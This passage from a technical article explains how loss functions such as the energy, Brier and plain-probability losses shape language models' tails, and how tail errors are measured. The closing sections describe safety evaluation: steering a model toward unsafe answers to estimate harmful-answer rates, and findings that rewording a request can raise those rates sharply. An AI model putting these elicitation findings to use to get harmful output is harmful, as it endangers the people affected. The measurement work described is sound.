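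where y is the true vector, E is an average, and x, x′ and x″ are independent samples from the model. The first part rewards samples close to the truth. The second rewards spread, which stops the model from always producing the same vector. With squared distances, the spread would cancel out and leave only the squared error of the average sample. Any power of the distance between 0 and 2 avoids this and makes the score strictly proper, and CALM uses a power of 1.

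The energy score is a kernel score, so it shares the Brier score's weakness on small amounts of stray probability. The training signal is also noisy in the tail, because CALM draws only eight samples per prediction, and an output with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of batches. A vector close to the truth can also decode into unrelated tokens. The developers reduced this risk by adding noise while training the decoder, which still recovered more than 99.9% of tokens.

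CALM's developers can't compute its perplexity, so they evaluate it with BrierLM, which estimates the Brier score from pairs of samples. The estimate adds one for each sample that matches the real text and subtracts one if the samples match each other. Its average is 2p(y) − Σ p(x)², which is the Brier score with the sign set so that higher is better. Two long samples almost never match, so the developers score runs of one, two, three and four tokens separately. BrierLM is the geometric mean of these four scores, multiplied by 100.

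Across sizes and checkpoints of ordinary transformers trained with log loss, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.966 with cross-entropy and a rank correlation of −0.991, so a model that improved on one measure almost always improved on the other. But the log and Brier scores can move in opposite directions once the training loss changes, as Shao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment shows. A good BrierLM score is therefore weak evidence about the tail of a model trained with a different loss.

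With four tokens per vector, a CALM model with 371 million parameters scored 5.72 on BrierLM, against 6.05 for a transformer with 281 million, and took 44% less computation to train. With one token per vector, the closest match to ordinary prediction, CALM took more computation than the comparable transformer and scored worse. The savings therefore come from grouping tokens and are not evidence that the energy score is a better loss.

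### Squared supervision of token identity

*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) tested the Brier score on a model that starts from noise and refines a whole passage of word embeddings. At each step the model predicts token probabilities and uses them to average the embeddings. Different probabilities can produce the same average, so squared error on the averaged embedding gives them the same loss. The paper's method, TIBF, applies the Brier loss directly to the token probabilities.

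Training started from a model trained with log loss and continued for 100,000 steps with each of three losses on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The embeddings stayed fixed, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Loss in continued training | Output perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Perplexity on real text | Repeated four-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 53.6 | 38.4 | 5.1% |
| Squared error on embeddings | 43.7 | 40.4 | 6.6% |
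| Brier | 34.9 | 41.6 | 9.8% |

GPT-2 Large found the Brier version's text much more predictable than the log version's, but the Brier version predicted real text worse and repeated itself nearly twice as often. With 1,024 refinement steps instead of 256, the repetition rate was 18% for the Brier version and 8% for the log version. An alternative estimate of perplexity on real text, which ignores part of the model's feedback, was slightly better for the Brier version, at 27.2 against 28.3. On a second dataset of much shorter texts, the Brier version repeated itself no more than the log version, but the main estimate of its perplexity on real text was again worse, at 55.5 against 46.4.

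Much of the improvement in perplexity under GPT-2 Large may come from ordinary sharpening. When Jiang and colleagues lowered the log version's temperature from 1 to 0.9, which requires no retraining, its output perplexity fell from 53.6 to 26.9, well below the Brier version's 34.9 at temperature 1.

### When to use these scores

For pretraining with a softmax, log loss is the safer choice, because models trained with the Brier or spherical score learn rare tokens slowly and did worse in the only direct comparison. These scores are worth trying late in fine-tuning if the finished system will return its most probable answer or compare a probability with a threshold. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five proper scores to train language models to forecast real events. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score, and the log-trained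 model had the best log score and the lowest calibration error. The differences in overall accuracy were smaller, so it makes sense to train with the score that matches how people will use the forecasts.

The Brier and spherical scores are riskier than log loss if many samples will later be drawn from the model and selected among, since sampling rarely produces a token whose probability has fallen close to zero. Anyone who switches should keep some log loss in the objective and track log loss on held-out text, separately for common and rare tokens. If log loss rises on rare tokens while the Brier score improves, that is a reason to stop or to increase the weight on log loss. It is also useful to check for repetition in text sampled at temperature 1, and to compare the new model with the original sampled at a slightly lower temperature. If the two perform equally well, the new loss has added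 little beyond what lowering the temperature would achieve.

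## Losses that discount unlikely tokens

A model trained with the Brier or spherical loss learns little from tokens to which it assigns low probability, a side effect of these losses being bounded. Some fine-tuning losses discount such tokens on purpose. The rationale is that a pretrained model already writes well, so a token it finds unlikely may be a mistake or just an odd choice of words, and learning it could do harm. However, these fine-tuning losses are improper, which means that even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, a model trained with them would not reproduce the true distribution.

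### From log loss to plain probability

If p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, the best-known family of such losses is

loss = (1 − p^a)/a.

As a approaches 0, this becomes log loss. At a = 1 it is 1 − p, which is the linear score from the rain example turned into a loss. Researchers usually call this the plain-probability loss. For any a above 0, the loss cannot exceed 1/a. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, trace the family to work from 2010 and 2018 on learning from data with wrong labels, where limiting the penalty stops a few mislabeled examples from dominating training.

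The slope of the loss with respect to p is −p^(a−1). Under a softmax, raising the observed token's logit raises p at a rate of p(1 − p). The product of the two is the slope of the loss with respect to that logit, −p^a(1 − p), so gradient descent pushes the logit up in proportion to p^a(1 − p).

| Probability of the observed token | Log loss | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.001 | about 0 |
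| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.09 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.09 | 0.035 |

The upward push on the correct token is largest at p = a/(1 + a). A model trained with log loss learns most from tokens to which it gave almost no probability. With plain probability as the objective, it learns most from tokens at 0.5, and equally from tokens at 0.1 and 0.9. The downward push on every other token shrinks by the same factor, p^a, so on a single example all these losses, unlike the Brier loss, change the model in the same direction and differ only in how far.

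Lin and Ie calculate how long a model takes to learn an answer to which it initially assigns a very low probability. Raising that probability from one in a million to one half, with other factors fixed, takes about 13 units of time under log loss, 2,000 at a = 0.5 and a million at a = 1. They also show, in a simple model, that wrong labels are slower to learn in the same way.

### The best prediction is sharper than the truth

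Suppose three tokens have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When expected loss is at its minimum, moving a little probability from one token to another doesn't change it, so q·p^(a−1) must be the same for every token, where q is the token's true probability and p is its predicted probability. For a below 1, this makes p proportional to q^(1/(1−a)). At a = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the best prediction squares the true probabilities and rescales them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At a = 1 and above, the best prediction puts all the probability on the first token. Lin and Ie prove this proportionality for a between 0 and 1, and note that log loss is the only strictly proper loss in that range.

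The loss sharpens a model's predictions exactly as sampling a perfect model at temperature 1 − a would. At a = 0.5, a user could in principle undo the effect by sampling at temperature 2. At a = 1, the equivalent temperature is 0, so the model puts all its probability on the most likely token and no sampling temperature can recover the rest of the distribution.

The least likely tokens lose the largest share of their probability. In the earlier example, where the source produces token A 99% of the time and token B 1% of the time, the best prediction for B is 0.6% at a = 0.1 and 0.01% at a = 0.5.

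This omission also makes the losses robust to errors. Suppose the right token follows a context in 90% of the training examples, and the other 10% are mistakes spread evenly over 100 tokens. At a = 0.5, the best prediction gives those 100 tokens a combined probability of only about 0.01%. The prediction would be the same if the 100 tokens were rare but valid continuations, and the model would then almost never produce them. Whether discounting helps therefore depends on how many of the unlikely tokens in the data are mistakes and how many are valid.

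These losses also worsen calibration. If one of two possible tokens appears 70% of the time, the optimal prediction for it is 84% at a = 0.5 and 100% at a = 1. The optimal constant prediction becomes sharper too. If a classifier reverted to the optimal constant for the plain-probability loss on unfamiliar inputs, it would be certain of the most common label, and a user who abstains when confidence is below 0.8 would never abstain on those inputs. However, these figures describe the optimum, and a short fine-tuning run usually stops well before reaching it.

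### Strong and weak base models

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared these losses on eight base models and 27 benchmarks. For mathematics, they fine-tuned on 67,000 worked solutions from the public NuminaMath-CoT collection. They also tried applying log loss only to tokens the model gave a probability of at least 0.2. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

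| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Log | Log, tokens above 0.2 | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

The result reversed on puzzles that are absent from pretraining data and ask a model to read words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Training with log loss raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 0% to 35%, while training with plain probability left it at 0% and made its wrong answers less similar to the right ones than before. On medical questions, the two losses' average scores differed by less than two points.

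Li and colleagues attribute this to how well the base model already predicts the training data. Before fine-tuning, the average probability of a training token was about 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 to 0.6 in medicine and mostly 0.01 on the puzzles. They argue that a model's few very unlikely tokens are mostly noise when it is usually right, but that on a completely unfamiliar task the unlikely tokens are what it has to learn, so a loss that discounts them leaves it with nothing to learn from.

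Further experiments support this. In mathematics, most of the harm from log loss came from the least likely 10% of tokens, and accuracy rose as a increased to about 1, then levelled off. On the puzzles, a = 0.1 worked best of the values tested. In general instruction-following, graders preferred the plain-probability model's answers 41% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter base model and 57% of the time with a 14-billion-parameter one, though the learning rates also differed.

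But sampling the log-loss model at a lower temperature might have achieved some of the same gain in mathematics, and the paper does not include that comparison. Li and colleagues sampled the mathematics answers at temperature 1, where a sharper model makes fewer mistakes. In medicine and on the puzzles they used temperature 0, which always takes the most likely token, so sharpening alone brings no benefit.

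It is also unclear whether the base model's knowledge matters as much as errors in the data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that both could already answer with over 80% accuracy. With clean labels, log loss gave higher accuracy than plain probability, at 95.0% against 93.4% on the larger model and 91.0% against 86.2% on the smaller. With some labels corrupted, accuracy fell to 27% on both models under log loss but stayed at 92% and 85% under plain probability. This fits their theorem, in which plain probability initially improves a strong model faster than log loss does, but only if enough labels are wrong. With no wrong labels, the same algebra implies that log loss initially improves even a strong model faster.

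### Other data, longer reasoning

In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) repeated the NuminaMath comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got a similar result, with plain probability scoring 37.3 and log loss 23.9. When they trained the same model on OpenR1-Math, another set of mathematical solutions, plain probability scored 32.2 and log loss 40.6, though two smaller models still did better with plain probability. In medicine, plain probability scored seven points higher than log loss on Qwen2.5-7B but nine points lower on LLaMA-3.1-8B. A model's strength in a subject is evidently not enough to predict which loss will work better.

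Length may be part of the answer. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on three sets of mathematical solutions that differed in length. The short solutions came from NuminaMath-CoT. Qwen3-4B wrote the medium ones in its ordinary mode and the long ones in its thinking mode, in which it tries out ideas and corrects itself. The table shows how many percentage points the models gained or lost when trained with plain probability instead of log loss.

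| Base model | Short (426 tokens on average) | Medium (1,337) | Long (9,062) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +14.6 | +1.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +13.7 | +0.9 | −8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.0 | +0.4 | −29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8.5 | +0.4 | −7.0 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that long traces contain many important tokens that are hard to predict, such as a "wait" that starts a correction, or the decision to stop. After training on the long traces with plain probability, Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 29,000 tokens, compared with 14,000 after training with log loss. Llama's answers were also longer with plain probability, but Qwen3-4B's were half as long, so failing to stop cannot be the whole explanation.

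Besides differing in length, the three sets have different authors, and training made one pass over the short set and three over each of the others. Yu and colleagues also used the same untuned settings for both losses. Still, the large gains in all three papers come mainly from NuminaMath-CoT, and it would be unwise to expect them from other data.

### What average accuracy hides

On the medium traces, the two losses gave nearly the same average accuracy. Yu and colleagues also measured pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 samples is correct. For Qwen3-4B, pass@16 was 69.6% with log loss and 62.5% with plain probability. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 68.1% and 61.0%. For the other two models, the scores under the two losses were within about a point of each other. Qwen3-4B's pass@16 was 62.8% before fine-tuning, so training with plain probability did not increase the number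 of problems it could solve in 16 attempts, even though it more than doubled the model's average accuracy.

*PriFT* (2026) reports a similar loss of variety with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each token's log loss by the model's current probability for that token and treats the multiplier as a constant. This gives the same gradient as maximizing the token's probability directly. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was almost certain about a large share of tokens, and drawing more samples stopped helping sooner than with other methods. *PriFT* attributes this to a feedback loop, in which a token that gains probability also gains weight in later updates.

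PriFT breaks the loop by taking the weights from the frozen base model. This helps because, with fixed weights, the best prediction is proportional to the true probability times the weight. Suppose three tokens have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the base model predicts them correctly. With those predictions as weights, the best prediction is 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, whereas maximizing plain probability would put everything on the first token.

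Values of a between 0 and 1 may offer a better compromise. Lin and Ie trained Qwen 3 0.6B on questions about financial reports, applying the loss to the probability of the whole answer. The model started with almost no chance of producing the right answer in the required format. It never learned to do so at a = 0.5 and above, but it reached 30.5% accuracy at a = 0.25, compared with 21.9% under log loss. When they replaced 20% of the training answers with wrong ones, accuracy was 29.6% at a = 0.25 and 15.6% under log loss. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the method estimates the gradient less accurately under log loss, so the choice of loss may not explain the whole gap. The right value of a also varied between models, as a larger Qwen model failed at 0.25 and succeeded at 0.15.

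### Related losses and their tails

Many other fine-tuning losses change the tail, and their best predictions show how. The table applies the calculation to two of the examples above.

| Loss | Best prediction for a truth of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Best prediction for B, true probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1% |
| Family above, a = 0.5 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.01% |
| Plain probability | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
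| 10% log, 90% plain probability | 0.82, 0.12, 0.06 | 0.10% |
| Forward and reverse cross-entropy, equal weights | 0.65, 0.23, 0.12 | 0.18% |
| Reverse KL with a strong entropy bonus | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | 9% |

**Loss truncation** drops the training examples with the highest log loss from each update. If it drops 1% of examples, a model can omit B entirely without increasing its loss, because the dropped examples are the ones containing B. Li and colleagues' version of log loss does this token by token, by counting only tokens with a probability above 0.2. A token below that threshold doesn't become more likely when it appears, but it becomes less likely whenever another token appears, so its probability sinks toward zero. A log score with a floor, which is more common as a reward than as a training loss, also has no slope below its cutoff.

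**Total variation**, the amount of probability a model misplaces, is zero when the model matches the true distribution. But the training data provide only one observed token at each position, and the total variation distance between that token and the model's prediction is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the token. Minimizing the average of this distance is the same as maximizing the average of p, which a model does by putting all its probability on the most likely token. Minimizing the distance to the true distribution requires an estimate of the true probabilities, perhaps from a larger model.

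**Reverse KL** averages over the model's distribution instead of the true one, which swaps how the two errors are treated. A model that omits B has a reverse KL of 0.010 nats, while one that puts any probability on an impossible token has an infinite reverse KL. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 method, MixCE, that combines forward cross-entropy (ordinary log loss) with reverse cross-entropy (the average of −ln q over the model's own outputs). An equal mixture sharpens common tokens about as much as a = 0.5 does, but reduces rare ones far less. If a token's true probability is one in a million and another token is nearly certain, the mixture cuts the rare token's probability about fifteenfold, while a = 0.5 cuts it a millionfold.

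**Entropy regularization** has the opposite effect. According to Li and colleagues, a method called GEM minimizes reverse KL with an entropy bonus, and its best prediction is proportional to q^(1/(1+γ)), where γ is the size of the bonus. This protects rare answers but also makes nonsense more likely. The table uses γ = 1. At that value, if each of 9,998 absurd tokens has a true probability of one in a billion, their combined share rises from 0.001% to 22%. A smaller bonus raises their share much less, to under 0.01% at γ = 0.1.

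Adding an entropy bonus to ordinary fine-tuning has a similar problem, because the model gets no feedback on whether the more varied outputs are any good. In *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), such a bonus made predictions more spread out but did not improve pass@32.

Another approach is to keep part of the base model's distribution. Xie and colleagues show that adding a log-loss term toward another distribution makes the training target a weighted average of that distribution and the data. If the base model gets a weight of 10%, the best prediction gives every token at least a tenth of its base probability. This protects rare, valid tokens but also keeps a tenth of the probability the base model gave to implausible ones. *LP-SFT* (2026) preserves only the relative proportions of the base model's top alternatives to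 the observed token, so the observed token can take probability from all of them.

Xie and colleagues' own method trains toward the observed token when the model already gives it high probability, and otherwise relies more on a blend of the model's and a teacher's predictions. It had the best average score in all ten settings, including 49.5 on the OpenR1-Math comparison that the plain probability objective lost. But it needs a teacher, and the researchers kept only the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each step, so the method offers little guidance about the far tail.

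A loss can discount some surprising tokens without sharpening the model's distribution. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning, a method in *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026), weights log loss by the entropy of the model's prediction, so a token that contradicts a confident prediction counts for little. The weight is the same for every token that could follow a given context, so if training treats it as a constant, the average update is still zero when the model matches the true distribution. However, the model will learn very slowly wherever it is confidently wrong.

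### Choosing a loss and catching a bad choice

Log loss is the right default if people will use the model's probabilities, if a later stage will search many samples, or if fine-tuning has to teach something new. Discounting is worth trying when the base model gives the training tokens an average probability near 0.8, the demonstrations are short and contain errors, and users will see only one answer. A high average can hide important exceptions, so it helps to read some of the tokens with probabilities below 0.2 before discarding them. Little is lost by discarding typos and arbitrary phrasings, but the model needs to learn corrections, unfamiliar names and the ends of answers.

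Someone who discounts unlikely tokens should probably start with a small a or keep some log loss in the mixture. If log loss has weight w and plain probability has weight 1 − w, the best prediction gives every token at least w times its true probability. With a 10% weight on log loss, the best prediction therefore understates a token's probability by at most a factor of ten.

The first comparison is with a log-loss model sampled at a lower temperature, since lowering the temperature takes no extra training and is easy to reverse. The second is of pass@k at a large k, against both the log-loss model and the base model. If single-sample accuracy improves while pass@k stalls or falls, the new loss has made the model more consistent but reduced its coverage. Other warning signs are a growing share of tokens with almost no entropy, answers that don't stop, and events that happen less often than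 the model's probabilities imply. If many training tokens had probabilities near zero at the start of training and still do at the end, the model has not learned them, and the remedy is to lower *a* or return to log loss.

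## Measuring the tail of a trained model

Researchers usually judge a language model by its average log loss on held-out human text. Both tail errors raise this number, so researchers can't use it to distinguish them. In the earlier example, the source produces token A 99% of the time and token B 1% of the time. Scattering 7.9% of the model's probability over nonsense raises log loss as much as cutting B's probability to one in a million, but only the scattering makes the model write nonsense.

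The average also hides errors that matter in long texts. If the model gives absurd tokens a total of 0.1% probability at each step, most 1,000-token texts it generates will contain at least one. Yet this adds only 0.001 nats per token to its log loss, which raises a perplexity of 20.00 to 20.02. The evaluation also doesn't measure what the model writes after such a token, because people wrote all the contexts in it.

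Log loss doesn't measure how far a model is from the true distribution, because nobody knows the entropy of human text. A loss of 3.0 nats per token could come from a perfect model of a source with an entropy of 3.0 or a flawed model of a source with an entropy of 2.8.

### A limit on every proper score

Switching to another proper score doesn't solve the problem. The theorem by Brehmer and Strokorb mentioned earlier applies to all proper scores, and a small example shows why.

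Suppose daily rainfall in centimetres follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A forecaster uses a mixture that gives a weight of 0.999999 to this distribution and one millionth to a heavy-tailed one, under which the probability of exceeding x is 1/(1 + x)². The true probability of more than 40 centimetres is about 4 in 10¹⁸. Under the mixture, it is about 6 in 10¹⁰, which is over a hundred million times too high, and the ratio grows without limit for larger amounts. But the mixture's density is never below 0.999999 times the true density, so its expected log loss is at most about a millionth of a nat above the minimum.

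The argument for other proper scores starts by supposing that the mixture is the truth. Forecasting the mixture must then score at least as well, on average, as forecasting the exponential. In 999,999 cases out of a million, the outcome comes from the exponential part, and the mixture may score slightly worse. In the remaining case, the outcome comes from the heavy-tailed part, and the mixture's gain must offset those losses. That gain can't exceed a fixed amount, the exponential forecast's shortfall when the heavy-tailed distribution is the truth, which Brehmer and Strokorb assume is finite. So the average loss in the other cases is at most about a millionth of that amount. A smaller heavy-tailed share reduces the penalty further, but any share above zero gives the forecast the wrong tail.

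The theorem concerns a quantity that grows without bound, which has no equivalent in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. With a finite number of outcomes, a model that misplaces a given share of its probability always incurs some minimum penalty under a strictly proper score, so the score can in principle detect the error. For a misplaced 1%, the shortfall is at least 0.0002 nats in log score and at least eight billionths in Brier score.

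Log loss is much less sensitive to ratios. If a token's true probability is one in a trillion and a model gives it one in a million, the model is wrong by a factor of a million, but its log loss rises by only about a millionth of a nat. The theorem also applies to numbers computed from whole texts, such as the length of an answer. Two models can have nearly the same expected score for predicting length even though one is far more likely to produce an answer of a hundred thousand tokens.

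### Checking the tail directly

Meteorologists and insurers have the same difficulty with extreme events, and they often respond by using scores that give extremes more weight. Brehmer and Strokorb's result applies to those scores too. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that using a whole class of scores doesn't avoid the problem, and proposes checking calibration above a high threshold instead.

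Their definition has two parts. The occurrence of extremes is right if outcomes exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts imply. The severity is right if those outcomes are spread above the threshold as the forecasts predict, so that a tenth of them fall in the most extreme tenth of the predicted excesses. A forecast that doubles every probability above the threshold gets severity right and occurrence wrong. A forecaster can also get occurrence right and severity wrong, for example by knowing how often calm and stormy conditions arise but guessing at random which applies today, and forecasting as if the guess were right. On average, this forecaster gives extremes the right frequency but underestimates their size.

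Tail calibration only partly solves this problem. It is formally defined as a limit as the threshold rises, but a dataset has too few observations above high thresholds to evaluate that limit. It also requires numerical outcomes, so it doesn't apply directly to tokens.

A rough version of the occurrence check works for tokens. At each position in a human text, the model's probabilities for all tokens below some level, such as one in 10,000, are added up. If these sums total 20,000 over a million positions, but only 12,000 of the tokens people wrote were below that level, the model puts too much probability in its tail. Repeating the count at several levels, and separately for familiar and unfamiliar contexts, helps locate the excess. But the count measures only the net error. If a model gives "volcano" too much probability and "isn" too little by the same amount, and both are below the level,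 the errors cancel.

### Languages with known probabilities

Checking the probabilities a model assigns to individual sentences requires knowing their true probabilities. LeBrun and colleagues built an artificial language in which these are known. For each of 500,000 unseen sentences from the language, they computed the log of the ratio of the model's probability to the true probability, which is negative when the model underestimates.

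Most of the log ratios were negative, but some of this is unavoidable. The average log ratio over sentences from the true source is minus the KL divergence, so it is negative for every imperfect model. The more informative result is that underestimation became disproportionately worse as sentences became rarer, and the researchers found no matching overestimation of the most common sentences.

To find out where the probability had gone, they made 30 random edits to each test sentence and scored the result after every edit, which gave 15 million corrupted sentences. Among sequences that were equally improbable in the artificial language, the model underestimated the probability of genuine sentences, was about right on those with a few edits, and overestimated those with many. It also overestimated the probability of random strings of tokens. A sentence's true probability therefore doesn't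 determine whether the model will overestimate or underestimate it.

Several follow-up experiments narrow down the cause:

- By about the fifth pass through the training data, the model gave training sentences of every rarity almost exactly their true probability, while its errors on unseen sentences remained. A check on the training data would have found nothing wrong.
- Errors on long sentences were larger than the average error per token multiplied by the length, so LeBrun and colleagues conclude that accumulated small errors are not the whole explanation.
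- Models that started from OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 weights made the same kinds of error.
- Errors were worse when the artificial language had lower entropy, as one would expect if models smooth their predictions too much.

This method evaluates a way of training rather than a finished model of English, which may be more useful to someone choosing a loss. They can train two small models on the same artificial language with different losses, then compare the models' errors on rare sentences and on corrupted ones. LeBrun and colleagues trained only with log loss, so their results don't show whether another loss would do better. The artificial sentences probably have less structure than real ones.

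### Comparing a model's own text with human text

A model's log loss on text sampled from the model itself gives its entropy. For a perfect model, this equals its log loss on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025), following a 2020 paper by Braverman and colleagues, calls a model entropy calibrated if the two numbers match. This test doesn't require the true probabilities, and it takes into account what the model writes.

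The table applies it to the source with tokens A and B and a vocabulary of 10,000. One model spreads 1% of its probability over nonsense tokens, another cuts B's probability to one in a million, and the last does both.

| Model | Log loss on real text (nats) | Entropy of its own text (nats) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 1% scattered over nonsense | 0.066 | 0.204 | +0.137 |
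| B cut to one in a million | 0.138 | 0.00001 | −0.138 |
| Both errors | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.00001 |

A positive gap points to implausible mass, which makes text incoherent. A negative gap points to omission, which tends to make text repetitive. As the last row shows, a model that makes both errors in equal measure still passes the test almost perfectly.

Cao and colleagues measured the gap in 19 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia), ranging from 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story from Reddit or a solution to a programming problem, and wrote up to 1,024 more. They used 5,000 examples from each dataset. The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a text. The entropy of the models' own text was higher and rose as the text grew longer.

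### How one rare token derails a text

Cao and colleagues explain the rise with a deliberately simple model. It stores its training tokens and generates text by sampling from them at random. If it draws a token that appeared only once in training, it "derails" and from then on samples from a distribution with much higher entropy. As in the earlier 5-gram demonstration, the model has learned too little about what follows such a token to continue sensibly.

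A small chance of derailing at each token adds up over a long text. If the chance is 0.05%, 5% of texts have derailed after 100 tokens and 39% after 1,000. If derailed text has 4 extra nats of entropy per token, the average entropy is 0.2 nats too high at token 100 and 1.6 at token 1,000.

The chance of derailing is the share of training tokens that occurred exactly once, or the singleton mass. (It equals the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass.) Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the word at rank i has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. After m training tokens, the words seen about once are those with a probability near 1/m, and their ranks are around m^(1/α). The number of such words grows at the same rate, and dividing by m gives a singleton mass proportional to

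m^(1/α − 1).

A thousand times as much data cuts the singleton mass to a tenth when α = 1.5, but leaves more than half of it when α = 1.1. In the second case, a larger sample keeps turning up new rare words.

The next table compares this prediction with the experiments. A fitted exponent of −0.1 means that the gap between entropy and log loss shrinks in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.1.

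| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Fitted, Llama 2 and Pythia | Fitted, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Reddit stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Increasing model size therefore reduces error only a little on prose and moderately on code. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. At the newer families' rates, an increase of that size would cut the error by about half on prose and by 82% on code. At an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as many parameters.

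The near-zero exponents for prose were measured directly and don't depend on how they are explained. The support for the singleton law is weaker. Both prose datasets have an α near 1, so the comparison is effectively between prose and code. The law describes the effect of more data, but the experiment compared models of different sizes, and all the Pythia models trained on the same data. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which requires α to be above 1, so the positive prediction for Wikipedia means little. Cao and colleagues call for more datasets and suspect that the newer families improve faster because their training data changed.

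### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning and lower sampling temperatures may help explain why chatbots can write long, coherent answers even though large base models derail. Cao and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and with the same base models sampled at temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. Both changes lowered the entropy of the generated text and raised the log loss on human text. The temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar for models of different sizes, which fits the finding that they have similar errors.

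Instruction tuning had a larger effect on the bigger Qwen2.5 models and left the largest with too little entropy, but this pattern did not hold in every family. An evaluator should therefore expect the gap to change sign between a base model and its chat version. A gap near zero after tuning may mean only that the model now omits more plausible text, which offsets the probability it still puts on implausible text, especially if log loss has risen.

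Cao and colleagues prove that a model can be entropy calibrated without increasing its log loss, assuming that one can train accurate predictors of future entropy, which is the entropy of the rest of the text after a given token. Their procedure uses these predictions to adjust each candidate token's probability. It can therefore lower the probability of a rare token that would lead to high-entropy text without lowering that of an equally rare token that wouldn't. The procedure is impractical as it stands because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

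### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Sometimes the goal is to estimate the probability of one kind of output, such as a harmful answer to a particular request. Drawing samples and counting the harmful answers can miss rare ones. If the probability is one in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 samples will contain no harmful answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They sample from a modified model that gives harmful answers often. To correct for the modification, they weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability for that text divided by the modified model's. Suppose 100 of 500 samples are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely than the modified one to write each of them. Each harmful answer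 then counts as 1/2,000, and the estimated rate is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000.

The method works best if the modified model writes the same harmful answers as the original, only more often. Angell and colleagues create the modified model by steering, which means adding a vector to the network's hidden states to push the model toward unsafe answers. They blend its predictions with the original model's and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They search these settings for the combination that should give the most reliable estimates.

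The paper tested five open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests, using 10,000 ordinary samples per request as the reference. Importance sampling matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The paper also reports much smaller estimates, down to 5 in 10¹², which are too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples.

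The models also looked less safe under repeated sampling. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of these answers may be harmless ones that the automated judge flagged by mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never wrote anything harmful.

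The estimated probability of a harmful answer to one wording of a request may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had a second model rewrite each request in 25 ordinary ways, and the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised Qwen2.5 7B's estimated probability from 0.0002 to 0.45. Using the estimates for a random 30% of the wordings, they could predict the worst case among the rest. However, both groups included rewordings of the same requests, so predicting the worst case for new subjects would probably be harder.

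Importance sampling as they use it requires access to the model's weights. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes a method that needs only generated text. It cuts a text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result according to a score, so that the texts drift toward extreme scores. Reweighting then gives an estimate of how likely such texts are under ordinary sampling. The researchers applied this to an 8-million-parameter model of children's stories, with readability as the score. Using about as many generated tokens as direct sampling, they reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling did. They consider their estimates in the far tail accurate only to the right order of magnitude.

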